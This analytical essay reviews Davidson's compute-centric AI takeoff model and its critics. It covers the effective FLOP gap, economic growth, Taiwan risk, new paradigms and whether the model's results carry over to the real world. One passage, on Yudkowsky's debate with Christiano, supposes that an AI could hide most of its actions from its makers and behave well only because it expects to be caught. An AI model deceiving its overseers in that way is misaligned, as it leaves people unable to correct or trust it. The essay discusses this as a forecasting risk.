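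The ARC result is the part of this evidence that later progress has clearly overtaken. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark as ARC-AGI-1, reported a verified score of 97.5% for that Anthropic model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a verified score of 98%. Both are well above the human average that Kannegieter quoted, though the hidden puzzles may not be exactly the same, and developers can train on similar public puzzles. High ARC scores do not show that AI can run a hospital ward, but the low scores Kannegieter cited are no longer evidence that models cannot abstract at all.

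Both high scorers are reasoning models, which raises the question of how the FTM should account for them. To train one, a developer gives a large language model problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. One could describe such a model as 2020 algorithms with more compute, or as the breakthrough Kannegieter was waiting for.

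Davidson's own wording fits the first description better, so in FTM terms reasoning training is one more gain in software. His AGI training requirement gives the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with the compute. Language models and reinforcement learning both existed in 2020, and developers combined them in this way at scale in 2024, within that window. Davidson had already discussed letting models think for longer as a substitute for a larger training run.

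This answer relies on a test that almost any discovery made by 2025 would pass. Kannegieter asked, more narrowly, whether compute would have produced the same ability without the discovery. Nobody has trained a plain 2020-style model large enough to find out. If no such model could have solved the puzzles, then the gain from reasoning training cannot be expressed as a multiple of 2020 compute, and the FTM's unit of measurement fails where Kannegieter said it would.

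Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats the change as a discovery. In it, Alexander's list of landmarks on the way to modern language models includes both chain of thought, dated 2024, and the transformer, the 2017 neural network design that these models use. If so, Kannegieter was right that an idea was missing but overestimated how much that mattered, since the idea arrived within about a year of his review. Whichever description is correct, this obstacle did not stop AI for long. The new results have less effect on Kannegieter's examples of unwritten expert knowledge and of rare events that no training set covers, because a computer can't easily check the answers in those cases.

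### Slower economic growth

In the FTM, automation makes the world economy larger, and a larger economy spends more on training. Kannegieter thinks Davidson overestimates the first effect, for three main reasons.

One objection is that firms may adopt AI that is worse than the people it replaces. The critic's example is a trader who earns $100,000 a year and brings his bank $150,000, and an algorithm that brings in $140,000 and has no salary. The bank gains by switching to the algorithm, but the work then produces $10,000 less a year. Davidson's formula assumes that AI at least matches the former human output, which follows from his definition of automating a task. A slightly worse algorithm could still meet that definition by running in more copies, if there is enough demand for the extra work. In the example, the loss of quality also matters less than whether the trader finds new work,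 because total output rises if his next job produces more than $10,000 a year.

A second objection is that the price of work falls once AI can do unlimited amounts of it, so a task that accounts for half of the economy before automation will account for much less afterwards. This is true, but the model already includes the effect. With the default substitution parameter, a hundredfold increase in work on one of two equally weighted tasks reduces that task's share of income from 50% to about 9%.

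His last reason is that displaced workers may not find equally productive jobs. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, found that each additional industrial robot in an American commuting area reduced employment there by about six workers. Telephone operators who lost their jobs to automatic switching in the twentieth century more often ended up in lower-paid occupations. Davidson accepts that the FTM should allow time for people to change jobs, but expects the effect to be small in AI research, where it matters most. AI might take over all of trucking and leave drivers without work, but he doesn't expect it to take over a whole job within AI research while other research jobs remain. He expects researchers to keep their jobs and spend more time on what AI can't do.

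Kannegieter suggested that automating half of all tasks might multiply output by 1.5 instead of 2, and that this would change the model's results dramatically. Davidson agreed that his assumptions about output were "aggressive and unrealistic", but doubted that the correction mattered much, because the share of output that people invest in AI changes far more than output does. A rough calculation supports him. Since the FTM ties the training budget to output, Kannegieter's correction makes the largest training run a quarter smaller, or about 0.12 OOMs. Davidson estimated that human investment alone adds half an OOM a year, so the delay would be three months. The full effect would be somewhat larger, since a smaller economy also supplies less equipment to the chip industry.

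Kannegieter also believed that weaker growth would slow software research in proportion, because Davidson uses the same formula for both, but the FTM calculates software research separately. Poor productivity in banks does not reduce the number of AI researchers or the quality of the systems that assist them, so Kannegieter would need to show that his three effects also occur inside AI laboratories.

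Davidson made an exception for wake-up, saying the difference would be large if disappointing growth delayed the moment when investors take notice. In the FTM, wake-up depends on what AI could do rather than what it has earned. Investors who wait for earnings would notice much later. If they noticed only after the 20% mark, part of takeoff would run at the slower growth rates that the model uses only for the years before wake-up. Davidson warns in his *Takeoff speeds report* that economic figures lag behind what AI can do, so a delay of this kind is plausible.

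### A war over Taiwan

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimated its lead over its rivals at about 20 months, and argued that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would freeze hardware progress until another firm caught up. He cited an April 2023 survey in which international relations scholars put the chance of a Chinese attack within a year at about 24% on average, though no attack occurred in that time. He also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which then put the chance of a full-scale invasion at 30% by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

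Nathan Helm-Burger, who commented on the review, accepted the argument for the next five years but expected new American factories to weaken it after that. Kannegieter replied that TSMC would keep improving in the meantime, and that a lot would have to go right for anyone to displace it. Davidson's reply to the review did not cover Taiwan.

How much an invasion would lengthen takeoff depends on when it happens. The Metaculus figure for 2030 implies a risk of somewhat over 5% a year, or about a 15% chance of an invasion during a three-year takeoff. A delay of 20 months, weighted by that chance, adds about three months on average. Most takeoffs would not be delayed, but a few would be delayed by well over a year. Even then, existing chips would still run and researchers could still improve algorithms, so only part of the growth in effective compute would stop. The risk barely changes the median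 takeoff length, but it is a good reason to give long takeoffs more weight than the simulations do.

### Breakthroughs that a smooth curve cannot show

Helm-Burger shares Kannegieter's main premise that larger language models are unlikely to become AGI, but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He thinks the obstacle is algorithms, and that developers already have more data and compute than they know how to use well. He expects language models to become good enough to read papers, extract hypotheses, write the code to test them and summarise the results. With that help, researchers could explore many more ideas, and he expects them to find new architectures that reason far better and need much less data and compute. AI would then suddenly improve much faster than the trend for existing models predicts.

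Davidson acknowledges that the FTM cannot represent a sudden jump. His Open Philanthropy summary lists the need for new paradigms as part of the strongest case for slow takeoff, and sudden jumps as part of the strongest case for fast takeoff.

The effect of a new paradigm on takeoff length depends as much on when it arrives as on how powerful it is. If language models reached the 20% mark and then stalled, and researchers needed 15 years to find a successor, takeoff would last at least 15 years, even if the successor took only a month to go the rest of the way. If researchers found the successor before language models reached 20%, takeoff might last only weeks.

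In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts a "sharp localized takeoff", in which a much more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI appears in a world that has not prepared for it. If he is right, a forecast based on scaling up present methods measures the wrong thing, because knowing how much compute language models need would not help much in estimating how much their successor needs. A small group might be able to afford the compute for that successor.

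The obvious reply is that someone would already have found a method this profitable. Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that people rarely make sudden breakthroughs they could have made years earlier. His examples, including wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, show that people can overlook simple ideas for a long time. They are weaker evidence about AI, where thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for this kind of improvement.

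One commenter answered Byrnes without assuming that language models will become AGI. He thought the present paradigm is still evidence about how fast the next one will improve, and that compute will probably remain a main driver of progress. He expected a takeoff of between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade. Alexander makes a related point in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, where he asks how different a paradigm AGI would need. He thinks it will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. The more AGI resembles present systems, the less reason there is to discard the compute trend.

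Reasoning models have not changed Byrnes's mind. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, which the host arranged after the abilities of newer AI surprised him, covers "brainlike AGI" as a qualitatively different next generation, and the idea that reinforcement learning adds only a thin layer of goal-directed behaviour to a language model. On that view, the advance that made Kannegieter's ARC evidence out of date only modestly extended the old paradigm, and the real breakthrough is still to come.

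Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known advocates of very fast takeoff. Both gave Davidson feedback on the report, but neither seems to have published a direct reply to it. Davidson discusses their views in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, where he describes the FTM as quantifying *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's argument that AI able to improve AI would bring accelerating growth. Yudkowsky doesn't say there whether takeoff would last weeks or years, so his argument doesn't conflict with the FTM's median of three years. Davidson thinks Yudkowsky's expectation of a faster takeoff comes more from the evolution of humans from apes, in which a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's came with vastly greater abilities. The FTM can treat that comparison as evidence that the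 gap is narrow, without assuming a jump.

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments is harder to fit into the model. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he accepted that a slightly weaker system usually comes before a powerful one, but denied that the weaker system need have much effect on the world. His example was AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which only became good enough to start replacing laboratory methods in its second version. He expected the same of AI that might deceive its makers. A system that could hide 95% of what it was doing might behave well because it would expect to be caught, and one that could hide everything might come only hours later. Davidson concedes in his summary that the FTM cannot predict when AI will be able to deceive people. The model could therefore correctly forecast a smooth rise in effective compute and still give no warning of a sudden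 change in behaviour.

Davidson finds the specific arguments for a discontinuity unconvincing. His 6% estimate covers only jumps equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, so it is less directly comparable to his critics' expectations than it looks. At the 2.5-fold annual growth in the original model, ten years of progress in effective compute comes to about 4 OOMs, which is his entire best-guess gap. At the twelvefold growth in the later update, a jump of 4 OOMs equals less than four years of progress, so it would not count as substantial, though it could still take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them almost overnight. This may be partly why he raised the chance of a takeoff of under a year by ten percentage points rather than six.

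Davidson's median depends more on the probability he assigns to a jump than on most of Kannegieter's objections. If the simulated results hold whenever there is no jump, and a jump means a takeoff of under a year, a 6% chance of a jump lowers the median from 2.9 years to about 2.6, and a 30% chance lowers it to about a year and a half. Davidson says discontinuities were not the main focus of his research and calls his estimate tentative. His critics have not offered a better-supported figure.

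## The objection that its results do not carry over to the real world

Kannegieter, Helm-Burger and Byrnes each named something the FTM leaves out. Another critic, who studied the model's code and received Davidson's comments on a draft, argued more generally that even if every input is right, a result that holds in the simulation may not hold in the real world.

Widening the effective FLOP gap on the model's website, and changing nothing else, gives an earlier arrival date. This follows from the equations, but the critic argues that Davidson needs "bridging premises" to turn it into a claim about actual AI. These are statements of what each quantity in the model stands for, with arguments that the real things affect each other as the equations describe. People who use simpler models often check such premises without thinking about it. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each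 gain by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Before applying it to a trade dispute, an analyst checks that there are at least two roughly rational parties with different aims, and chooses another model if not. Davidson argues at length for the value of each input, but the critic finds no clear statement of when the equations themselves are reliable.

The critic tests this on two takeaways from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Davidson offers them even to readers who reject the framework, so they should be the conclusions that depend least on the model.

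### Slower takeoff, earlier AGI

Davidson's first takeaway is that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier, because a wide gap slows takeoff but also means that useful AI comes sooner and helps for longer.

The critic replies that evidence rarely changes one belief at a time. Somebody who comes to believe in a wider gap has a reason for it, and the reason may bear on other inputs too. Suppose a reader starts from Davidson's best guesses, then learns that practical obstacles make it much harder for AI to get beyond the first 20% of tasks. The critic has this reader make three changes and leave the AGI training requirement alone, on the grounds that it allowed for such obstacles from the start:

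| Input | Davidson's best guess | Critic's value | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective FLOP gap | 1e4 | 1e7 | The later tasks are much harder to automate than the first 20% |
| Substitution parameter ρ in research | −0.5 | −1.25 | Plentiful AI work makes up less well for scarce human work |
| Trade between training and runtime compute | Allowed | Removed | If AI is costly to integrate, firms will want only systems that are cheap to run |
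| AGI training requirement | 1e36 FLOP | 1e36 FLOP | No change |

The critic reports that these settings make takeoff slower and AGI later, which is the opposite of Davidson's takeaway. The critic does not report the size of the change.

The three changes push the forecast in different directions. Widening the gap lowers the compute needed for the 20% mark from 1e32 to 1e29 FLOP, which lengthens takeoff and, by itself, brings AGI forward. The lower ρ reduces how much early AI helps research. Unlimited AI work on half of the research tasks now speeds up research by at most 3.5 times, down from eight, and on three quarters of them by at most 12 times, down from 64. The third change, which affects the arrival date most directly, lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the trained system more computing power when it runs. Davidson estimated that this cuts the training run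 needed for full automation by one to three OOMs and brings the best-guess arrival date forward by about five years.

This gives Davidson a good reply. The training requirement stays at 1e36 FLOP on paper, but developers in the critic's scenario must do a run of that size, whereas before they could have automated everything with a run of 1e33 to 1e35. In practice the critic has made full automation ten to a thousand times harder, and the takeaway applies only when difficulty stays the same. The critic does not say whether AGI would still come later with the trade left in place. The reason for removing the trade has also become weaker, since reasoning models use a lot of compute on each answer and firms pay for them anyway.

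The gap and ρ are less closely linked than the critic suggests, because a task can be very hard to automate and still be easy to work around. If AI is bad at choosing experiments, for example, a laboratory might partly compensate by running more of them.

Davidson's own simulations contain a simpler counterexample than the critic's. When he ran the FTM with his best guesses but without automation, takeoff lasted 12 years instead of five. The gap and the training requirement were the same in both runs, so the slower takeoff came with a later AGI. His post also says takeoff could be slow either because AGI is much harder to develop than AI at the 20% mark, or because progress after that mark is slow, for instance if chip production is hard to expand. Only a large difference in difficulty makes AGI come earlier, while slow progress lengthens takeoff and delays AGI. The takeaway that a slower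 takeoff means an earlier AGI is therefore true only when takeoff is slow because the gap is wide. Davidson is more careful in his longer summary, where he says that the size of the gap controls the trade-off.

The critic says Davidson must show that, once the training requirement is fixed, the causes of slow takeoff are roughly independent of the causes of late AGI. This condition is stronger than he needs. If wide gaps tended to go with easy substitution, the inputs would be dependent, but his conclusion would be even safer. His conclusion fails only if whatever comes with a wide gap delays AGI by more than the earlier help from AI brings it forward. He roughly estimates that this help brings AGI forward by three years for every two years of takeoff, so the other changes would have to be large.

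### Whether correlated inputs answer the objection

The critic's example assumes that inputs are correlated, and Davidson had already allowed for some of this by correlating several inputs in the 10,000 random runs behind the three-year median. In those runs, growth in spending on one area of AI is strongly correlated with growth in the others. High training requirements are less strongly correlated with wide gaps and slower growth in investment. Davidson thinks he made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the shortest and longest takeoffs.

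These links do more to protect the median than the takeaway. The main ones Davidson lists do not connect the gap with ρ or with the runtime trade, as the critic's example does. He also got the exchange rate of two years for three from separate experiments with the model, not from the random runs. He could have checked the takeaway against those runs by grouping those with similar training requirements and seeing whether, within each group, longer takeoffs came with earlier arrival dates. His summary plots takeoff length against arrival date, but for all the runs at once, so the effect of AGI's difficulty obscures this relationship.

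In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of a draft had asked for something close to this check. Davidson's sensitivity analysis changed one input at a time and held the rest at their default values. The reviewer warned that this misleads if an input matters more, or less, when the others are not at their defaults. The reviewer suggested averaging each input's effect over all the values the others might take, doing the same for every pair of inputs, and reporting how closely each input tracks the results across all the random runs. A table of paired effects would show how much the effect of the critic's combination differs from the sum of the separate effects.

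No set of correlations, however, can add a process that the equations leave out. The critic's second example depends on two such processes.

### Takeoffs of more than ten years

Davidson's second takeaway is that takeoff will not last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. He bases this partly on running the FTM, where he could rarely get a takeoff that long without assuming a very high training requirement.

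As a counterexample, the critic describes a world in which AI automates the easy tasks fairly quickly, but the later ones need high-quality data that developers do not have. Progress disappoints, investors withdraw, and AGI takes much longer. Takeoff is slow even though the compute needed to train AGI was never especially large. The FTM cannot produce this outcome because it has no term for data and nothing in the simulation makes investors lose interest after wake-up. When a reader asked about profit incentives, Davidson called their absence "a significant weakness of the report".

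How much the experiment should change a reader's mind depends on what they already believed. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to a long takeoff with a modest training requirement, and 15 of those 20 percentage points go to worlds where AI runs short of data. Davidson's difficulty in producing long takeoffs counts against the other five points at most, because the FTM cannot represent worlds with a data shortage. Davidson told the critic that many people have not thought about the future in enough detail to divide up their probabilities like this. The critic took this as a further reason for caution, because such people are the most likely to adopt the model's assumptions without noticing.

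Davidson also argues informally for the takeaway, saying that AI progress is already fast and will probably get faster. The critic objects that if these claims come from the model, Davidson cannot use them to defend it, and if they don't, he has not said what supports them. This is partly unfair, since he cites measured rates of progress in algorithms and chips that do not depend on the FTM. But those measurements do not show that progress will stay fast throughout takeoff, and in the critic's world it does not.

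Whether a shortage of data is a counterexample to the takeaway depends on what "hard to develop" means. It is one if the phrase means needing a lot of compute, as it does in Davidson's experiment. If the phrase covers every kind of obstacle, including data, the shortage is not a counterexample, but the takeaway then has very little content, because a takeoff of more than ten years is itself a sign that something was hard.

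The slump is the less convincing half of the critic's argument. At the 20% mark, AI could already add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, so investors would have less reason to leave than if it had no customers. Still, adoption may lag far behind what AI could do. A shortage of data would prolong takeoff even without a slump, provided that it mostly affects the later tasks.

### Tasks that do not exist yet

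In the FTM, AI automates a fixed list of tasks, the cognitive tasks of 2020, while real economies keep adding new ones. Davidson himself guesses that people have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, when most people farmed, yet people still have plenty of work. AI that could do every cognitive task of 2020 might therefore still leave people with important work. This matters because the model's fastest growth comes when AI takes over the last cognitive tasks and human labour no longer limits growth.

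Davidson acknowledges in a note to his summary that the set of tasks is not really fixed. He advises users who expect important new tasks to lower ρ and to set an AGI training requirement that covers those tasks as well. A lower ρ imitates new tasks because it makes automated work matter less. A hundredfold increase in work on one of two equally weighted tasks leaves that task with about 9% of income at Davidson's ρ of −0.5, but only about 0.3% at −1.25. Nearly all of the income then goes to the work AI has not taken over, much as it would if people had moved on to something new.

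The critic thinks the remedy undermines the model. The new tasks that exist when AGI arrives depend on how long it takes to arrive, so the training requirement is no longer a fixed number. To choose a requirement, a user must first predict when AGI will arrive, which the model is supposed to predict. The user must also assume that the model's equations still work after the meaning of their inputs has changed.

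The critic compares this second problem to the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour in response. For example, in some periods unemployment had been lower in years of higher inflation, which suggested that a government could raise employment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and firms expected the higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappeared. In the critic's harsher version, the relationships in the FTM would have to hold despite changes both in the world and in what the user takes the inputs to mean.

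In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer finds a similar weakness in another of Davidson's substitutions. Davidson accounts for firms' difficulty in automating part of a job by narrowing the effective FLOP gap. The reviewer agrees that this difficulty and a narrower gap would both shorten takeoff, but doubts that they would produce the same kind of takeoff. In a software singularity, for example, each improvement speeds up the next without limit, which can happen only if the delay before researchers use an improvement shrinks towards zero. A minimum delay would therefore rule out a software singularity, while a narrower gap would not.

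New tasks matter less to the three-year median than to the longer estimates. People can invent only so much work in three years, and the critic accepts that if AGI comes soon and takeoff is fast, the training requirement will be close to the one for today's tasks. Over 20 years the set of tasks could change a great deal. Two scenarios are therefore consistent: either takeoff is short and new tasks hardly matter, or new tasks that AI cannot do keep appearing and slow research down, which leaves time for still more of them. The FTM can represent only the short takeoff, so its results are no evidence about which is more likely. New tasks could also have the opposite effect. The reviewer notes that before AI automates all human work, it will probably be doing valuable kinds of work that people never could, perhaps including research, and asks how hard it would be to add them to the production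 functions.

From this, the critic concludes that anyone who expects important new tasks should stop using the FTM. That seems too strong, since Davidson's definition of takeoff counts only the tasks of 2020. New tasks affect his estimate through the speed of research, so the FTM is still useful to anyone who expects research in particular to gain few tasks that AI cannot do within a few years.

### Known biases in an untested model

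Davidson lists the model's limitations and says which way most of them push the result. The critic thinks this is premature and offers a parody in which someone predicts how many meals a person will eat next week by multiplying the number of that person's children by a random whole number between 0 and 10,000. The forecaster then admits that the estimate will be too low if people are hungrier next week and too high if they are poorer. Both caveats are worthless, however careful they sound, because the estimate had nothing to do with meals in the first place.

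The critic grants that Davidson's work contains far more insight than the parody. Its parts also have independent support. Effective compute is a product by definition, and economists have used the rule linking research to progress and the formula for combining tasks in many other settings. If a forecaster gets the main process roughly right and knows that a delay is missing, it is sensible to say that the forecast is too short. The parody is a stronger objection to Davidson's personal probabilities, which start from the simulation's output and add corrections, because the corrections don't help if the output is uninformative. Some of the listed biases also have no clear direction. For example, ignoring deployment delays pushes the forecast both ways, and the net result depends on how one defines takeoff.

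A strict enough demand for bridging premises would rule out nearly every forecast of something that has never happened. Weather forecasters can justify their models by comparing past predictions with the actual weather, but there have been no earlier AI takeoffs to compare with. The reviewer likens Davidson's project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but still thinks it valuable as a baseline that people can criticise and later check against events.

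The reviewer proposes some partial tests:

- Start the model in 2012 and see how well it predicts the following ten years.
- Weight tasks by their economic value in 2000 or 2010, and see whether the forecast changes.
- Pick out the earliest surprising predictions, for around 2027, and wait.

The reviewer is not enthusiastic about any of them and notes that Davidson probably already chose some inputs to fit the past decade. Davidson writes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that his views could earn credibility if his forecasts about the years before AGI come true, and that he should change his mind if they don't. In one such comparison, effective compute has already grown much faster than in the original model. But the model's growth rate reflects its settings, which a user can correct without learning whether the equations are sound.

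Some of the disagreement is about how strongly to word the conclusions. In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch AI says that the FTM is "meant to illustrate" the future of AI, and then that it helps answer how long full automation will take. The second claim needs much more defence than the first. The reviewer asked Davidson to present his conclusions as those of the model for given inputs, and his June 2023 abstract does so, attributing the three-year figure to "the model's median prediction". The takeaways in his January post lack this qualification, and the critic's argument is strongest against them. Davidson does not seem to have published a reply to that argument.

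The critic worries that readers faced with a complicated model and more than 200 pages of explanation from a large funder will anchor on the model's headline numbers and express their disagreements as changes to its inputs. Policy may later depend on the result. The critic would therefore prefer forecasters to set out the stories behind their models and argue over those, which would have brought the data-starved world into the discussion earlier. But a story also has bridging premises, and its author can leave them unstated just as easily.

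## Dispute over how much harder full automation is than partial automation

Several of the disagreements depend on the width of the effective FLOP gap. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson ranks it second, after the AGI training requirement, among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. With his best guesses, which include a gap of 4 OOMs, takeoff in the FTM lasts about five years. When the critic who studied the model's code raised both the training requirement and the gap, the latter to 7 OOMs, takeoff lasted about 8.6 years. On these figures, each extra OOM adds a little over a year, so Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs corresponds to takeoffs lasting from a year or two to about a decade.

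### Where the 4 OOMs come from

When Davidson wrote, nobody had built AI at either end of the gap, so he inferred its size from earlier AI systems, brains, and how firms automate work. He gave each kind of evidence a weight from one to five.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of the AI of 2022 | Under about 9 OOMs | 3 |
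| Differences in difficulty between domains | About 5 OOMs, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size across animals | About 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Practical barriers to partial automation | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The estimate from progress within a domain starts with OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute to train, and Davidson adds a factor of three for better algorithms, which makes 2.5 OOMs. From his sense of how much better GPT-3 was, he guesses that two more improvements of that size, or 5 OOMs, would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. He then lowers the figure to about 4, because later developers found that training on more data gets more out of each OOM, and finally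 moves back towards 5 because paid work is more varied than language tasks. The estimate depends on his impression of the difference between two models, and Davidson himself warns that people may be poor judges of differences between systems much less capable than they are.

Davidson also compared how soon AI masters different tests, using projections by Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the report. Finnveden had extrapolated the GPT models' scores on a set of language benchmarks, and projected that they would pass 90% on the easiest benchmark about 4 or 5 OOMs before the hardest. Davidson cut this gap to 3 OOMs to allow for more efficient training, then added 2 because jobs differ from each other more than language tests do. The projections are based on measured scores, but the two adjustments are guesses, and each is large compared with the final estimate of 5 OOMs.

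Another comparison suggests that some kinds of task take far more compute to learn than others. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, was about the same size as GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models. Its training took about 2e23 FLOP against GPT-1's 1e19, a difference of more than 4 OOMs. AlphaStar learned by reinforcement learning, so if some jobs need that kind of training and others don't, the gap could exceed 4 OOMs. But AlphaStar used much of that compute because DeepMind trained it against a league of rival versions of itself, and other skills may not need that.

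Horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors, is the amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a change has improved it. Feedback is almost immediate when a model is trained to predict the next word, but training one to manage a project might require a month of work before each update. If AI could do a fifth of tasks with ten-second training horizons but needed month-long horizons for the rest, the gap between partial and full automation would be more than 5 OOMs. Davidson gives this argument little weight because he considers the concept debatable and doesn't know which horizons either system would need. The estimate also assumes that AI can't combine skills learned on short tasks to do long ones.

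Evidence from brains suggests a much narrower gap. Studies suggest that people with 10% larger brains have IQs about 4.5 points higher. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson thinks this would cross the gap. A model ten times as large usually trains on ten times as much data, so it needs about 100 times as much compute, or 2 OOMs. Davidson describes the brain-size extrapolation as "extrapolating heroically", which is fair, because it extends a pattern among people with fairly similar brains to brains ten times the size.

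The data assumption is also doubtful. People with larger brains don't live through ten times as much experience, so by analogy a tenfold increase in compute might be enough, which would make the gap 1 OOM. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* raises the same problem. Species with more neurons in the cortex do take longer to develop. Cats learn to look for a hidden object at about two weeks, and human babies at about eight months. But the reviewer knew of no evidence for this pattern among people, and concluded that Davidson should halve this estimate.

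Estimates of the gap based on comparing species depend on which animal is chosen. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software", which gives a gap of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude if AI as capable as a chimpanzee could do 20% of tasks. If rats could have evolved to do 20% of human work, which he calls "not crazy", the gap would be 4 to 6 orders of magnitude. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, but nobody has evidence about how much paid work either animal could have evolved to do.

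Practical barriers could make the gap narrower still. Davidson gives an example in which the economy has 100 small tasks and every job consists of 90 of them. AI learns the tasks in random order, but a firm cannot automate any of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks, because dividing the work between people and machines is too awkward. For a long time, AI would have almost no economic effect. Then firms would automate parts of most jobs at about the same time, and the rest of the work soon afterwards, so the 20% mark would come shortly before the 100% mark. The length of the gap depends on the 80-task threshold, which Davidson chose only as an illustration.

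Davidson's overall estimate of 4 OOMs draws on a weighted average of these figures, but he adjusts it based on the AGI training requirement. His best guess for the gap is 2 to 3 OOMs if the requirement is 1e30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 OOMs if it is 1e38 FLOP or more.

This explains most of the difference between his gap and Kokotajlo's 2 OOMs. With Kokotajlo's training requirement of 3e29 FLOP, a gap of 4 OOMs would have put the 20% mark at 3e25 FLOP, only ten times the compute used for PaLM, the largest run in 2022. Davidson thinks that even 1e27 would not have been enough. If he is right, a requirement of 3e29 allows a gap of at most 2.5 OOMs. The two forecasters therefore roughly agree about the gap for a given requirement, but their requirements differ by a factor of about three million. The later *Takeoff speeds update* lowered the requirement to 1e32, which is also a reason to narrow the gap.

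### Whether to average the evidence

The reviewer classed this evidence as one of the most serious problems in the report. The reviewer's questionnaire is unsigned, but it includes a request that Davidson frame the question with Moravec's picture of rising water. In the published *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson credits that point to David Schneider-Joseph and thanks him for feedback, so he is probably the reviewer.

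*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* mainly objects that AI's progress within one domain is little evidence of how much harder some tasks are than others, which is what the gap measures. AI already plays some games better than any person but has barely begun to do other work. Davidson had calculated that going from an intermediate amateur at Go to the best player in the world takes 1 to 3 OOMs of training compute. The reviewer objects that this range is too wide in one respect, because only the very best players can make a living from the game, and too narrow in another, because it covers only one game. Davidson partly allows for the objection about pay by starting from just below professional level, which gives 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs, and he treats the figures for a single domain as underestimates.

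The reviewer accepts brain size and IQ as evidence only for a minimum gap between partial and full automation. People with an IQ of 85 can earn money at some jobs, and more demanding jobs need a higher IQ, so the range of human ability says something about the range of paid work. But jobs also differ in how well they suit machines. Full automation must cover both the jobs that are hard for people and the jobs that are awkward for machines, which takes longer than moving up the IQ scale alone. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson makes much the same criticism of his own evidence, saying that the comparisons with chimpanzees and with IQ "completely ignore" AI's uneven strengths because they treat intelligence as a single scale. For example, a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head.

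If several figures are minimums, averaging them is a mistake, because the true value is at least as large as the largest of them. The reviewer therefore thinks Davidson should roughly take the largest minimum, and finds the minimum from Finnveden's benchmarks particularly convincing. The reviewer also notes that some of the differences may add up. If language tasks alone span more than 4 OOMs, and tasks that need reinforcement learning take 4 OOMs more compute, the easiest language task and the hardest reinforcement learning task could be more than 8 OOMs apart.

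The reviewer's range of 8 OOMs implies a gap of a little over 5, because the reviewer measures from the easiest useful task to the hardest, while Davidson's gap begins only when AI can do 20% of tasks. In the FTM, the whole range is one and a half times as wide as the gap. Taking the largest minimum is also likely to give too high an estimate when all the minimums are guesses, because the largest is likely to be one that somebody guessed too high. Practical barriers push the estimate down too, and no rule about minimums takes them into account. The reviewer's argument is a good reason to move from 4 OOMs towards 5 or 6, but it doesn't change the upper end of Davidson's range.

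The reviewer thinks there is a good chance that a new algorithmic trick, of a kind the FTM can't represent, will bring a much earlier and faster takeoff than Davidson expects. If no such trick appears and something like the FTM applies, the reviewer expects a slower takeoff than Davidson does, because the gap in difficulty between partial and full automation is probably wider than he estimates.

### The curve in the code

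The FTM needs a compute figure for every share of tasks, including shares below 20%. The program calculates all these figures from the AGI training requirement (*top* in the code) and the gap. It divides *top* by powers of *unit*, the seventh root of the gap, and interpolates between the listed points on a logarithmic scale.

The critic noticed an odd consequence. Suppose a forecaster learns that the hardest tasks need much larger reinforcement learning runs than expected, but still believes that scaled-up language models can do the easiest 20%. The forecaster raises the AGI training requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP and widens the gap from 1e4 to 1e7, so that the 20% mark stays at 1e32. The table shows how many FLOP each share of tasks then requires, with the critic's replacement curve in the last column.

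| Share of tasks | Formula in the code | 1e36, gap 1e4 | 1e39, gap 1e7 | 1e39, gap 1e7, critic's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |
| 50% | top / unit^4 | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 20% | top / unit^7 | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | top / unit^8.5 | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | top / unit^9.5 | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |
| 0% | top / unit^10.5 | 10^30 | 10^28.5 | 10^30 |

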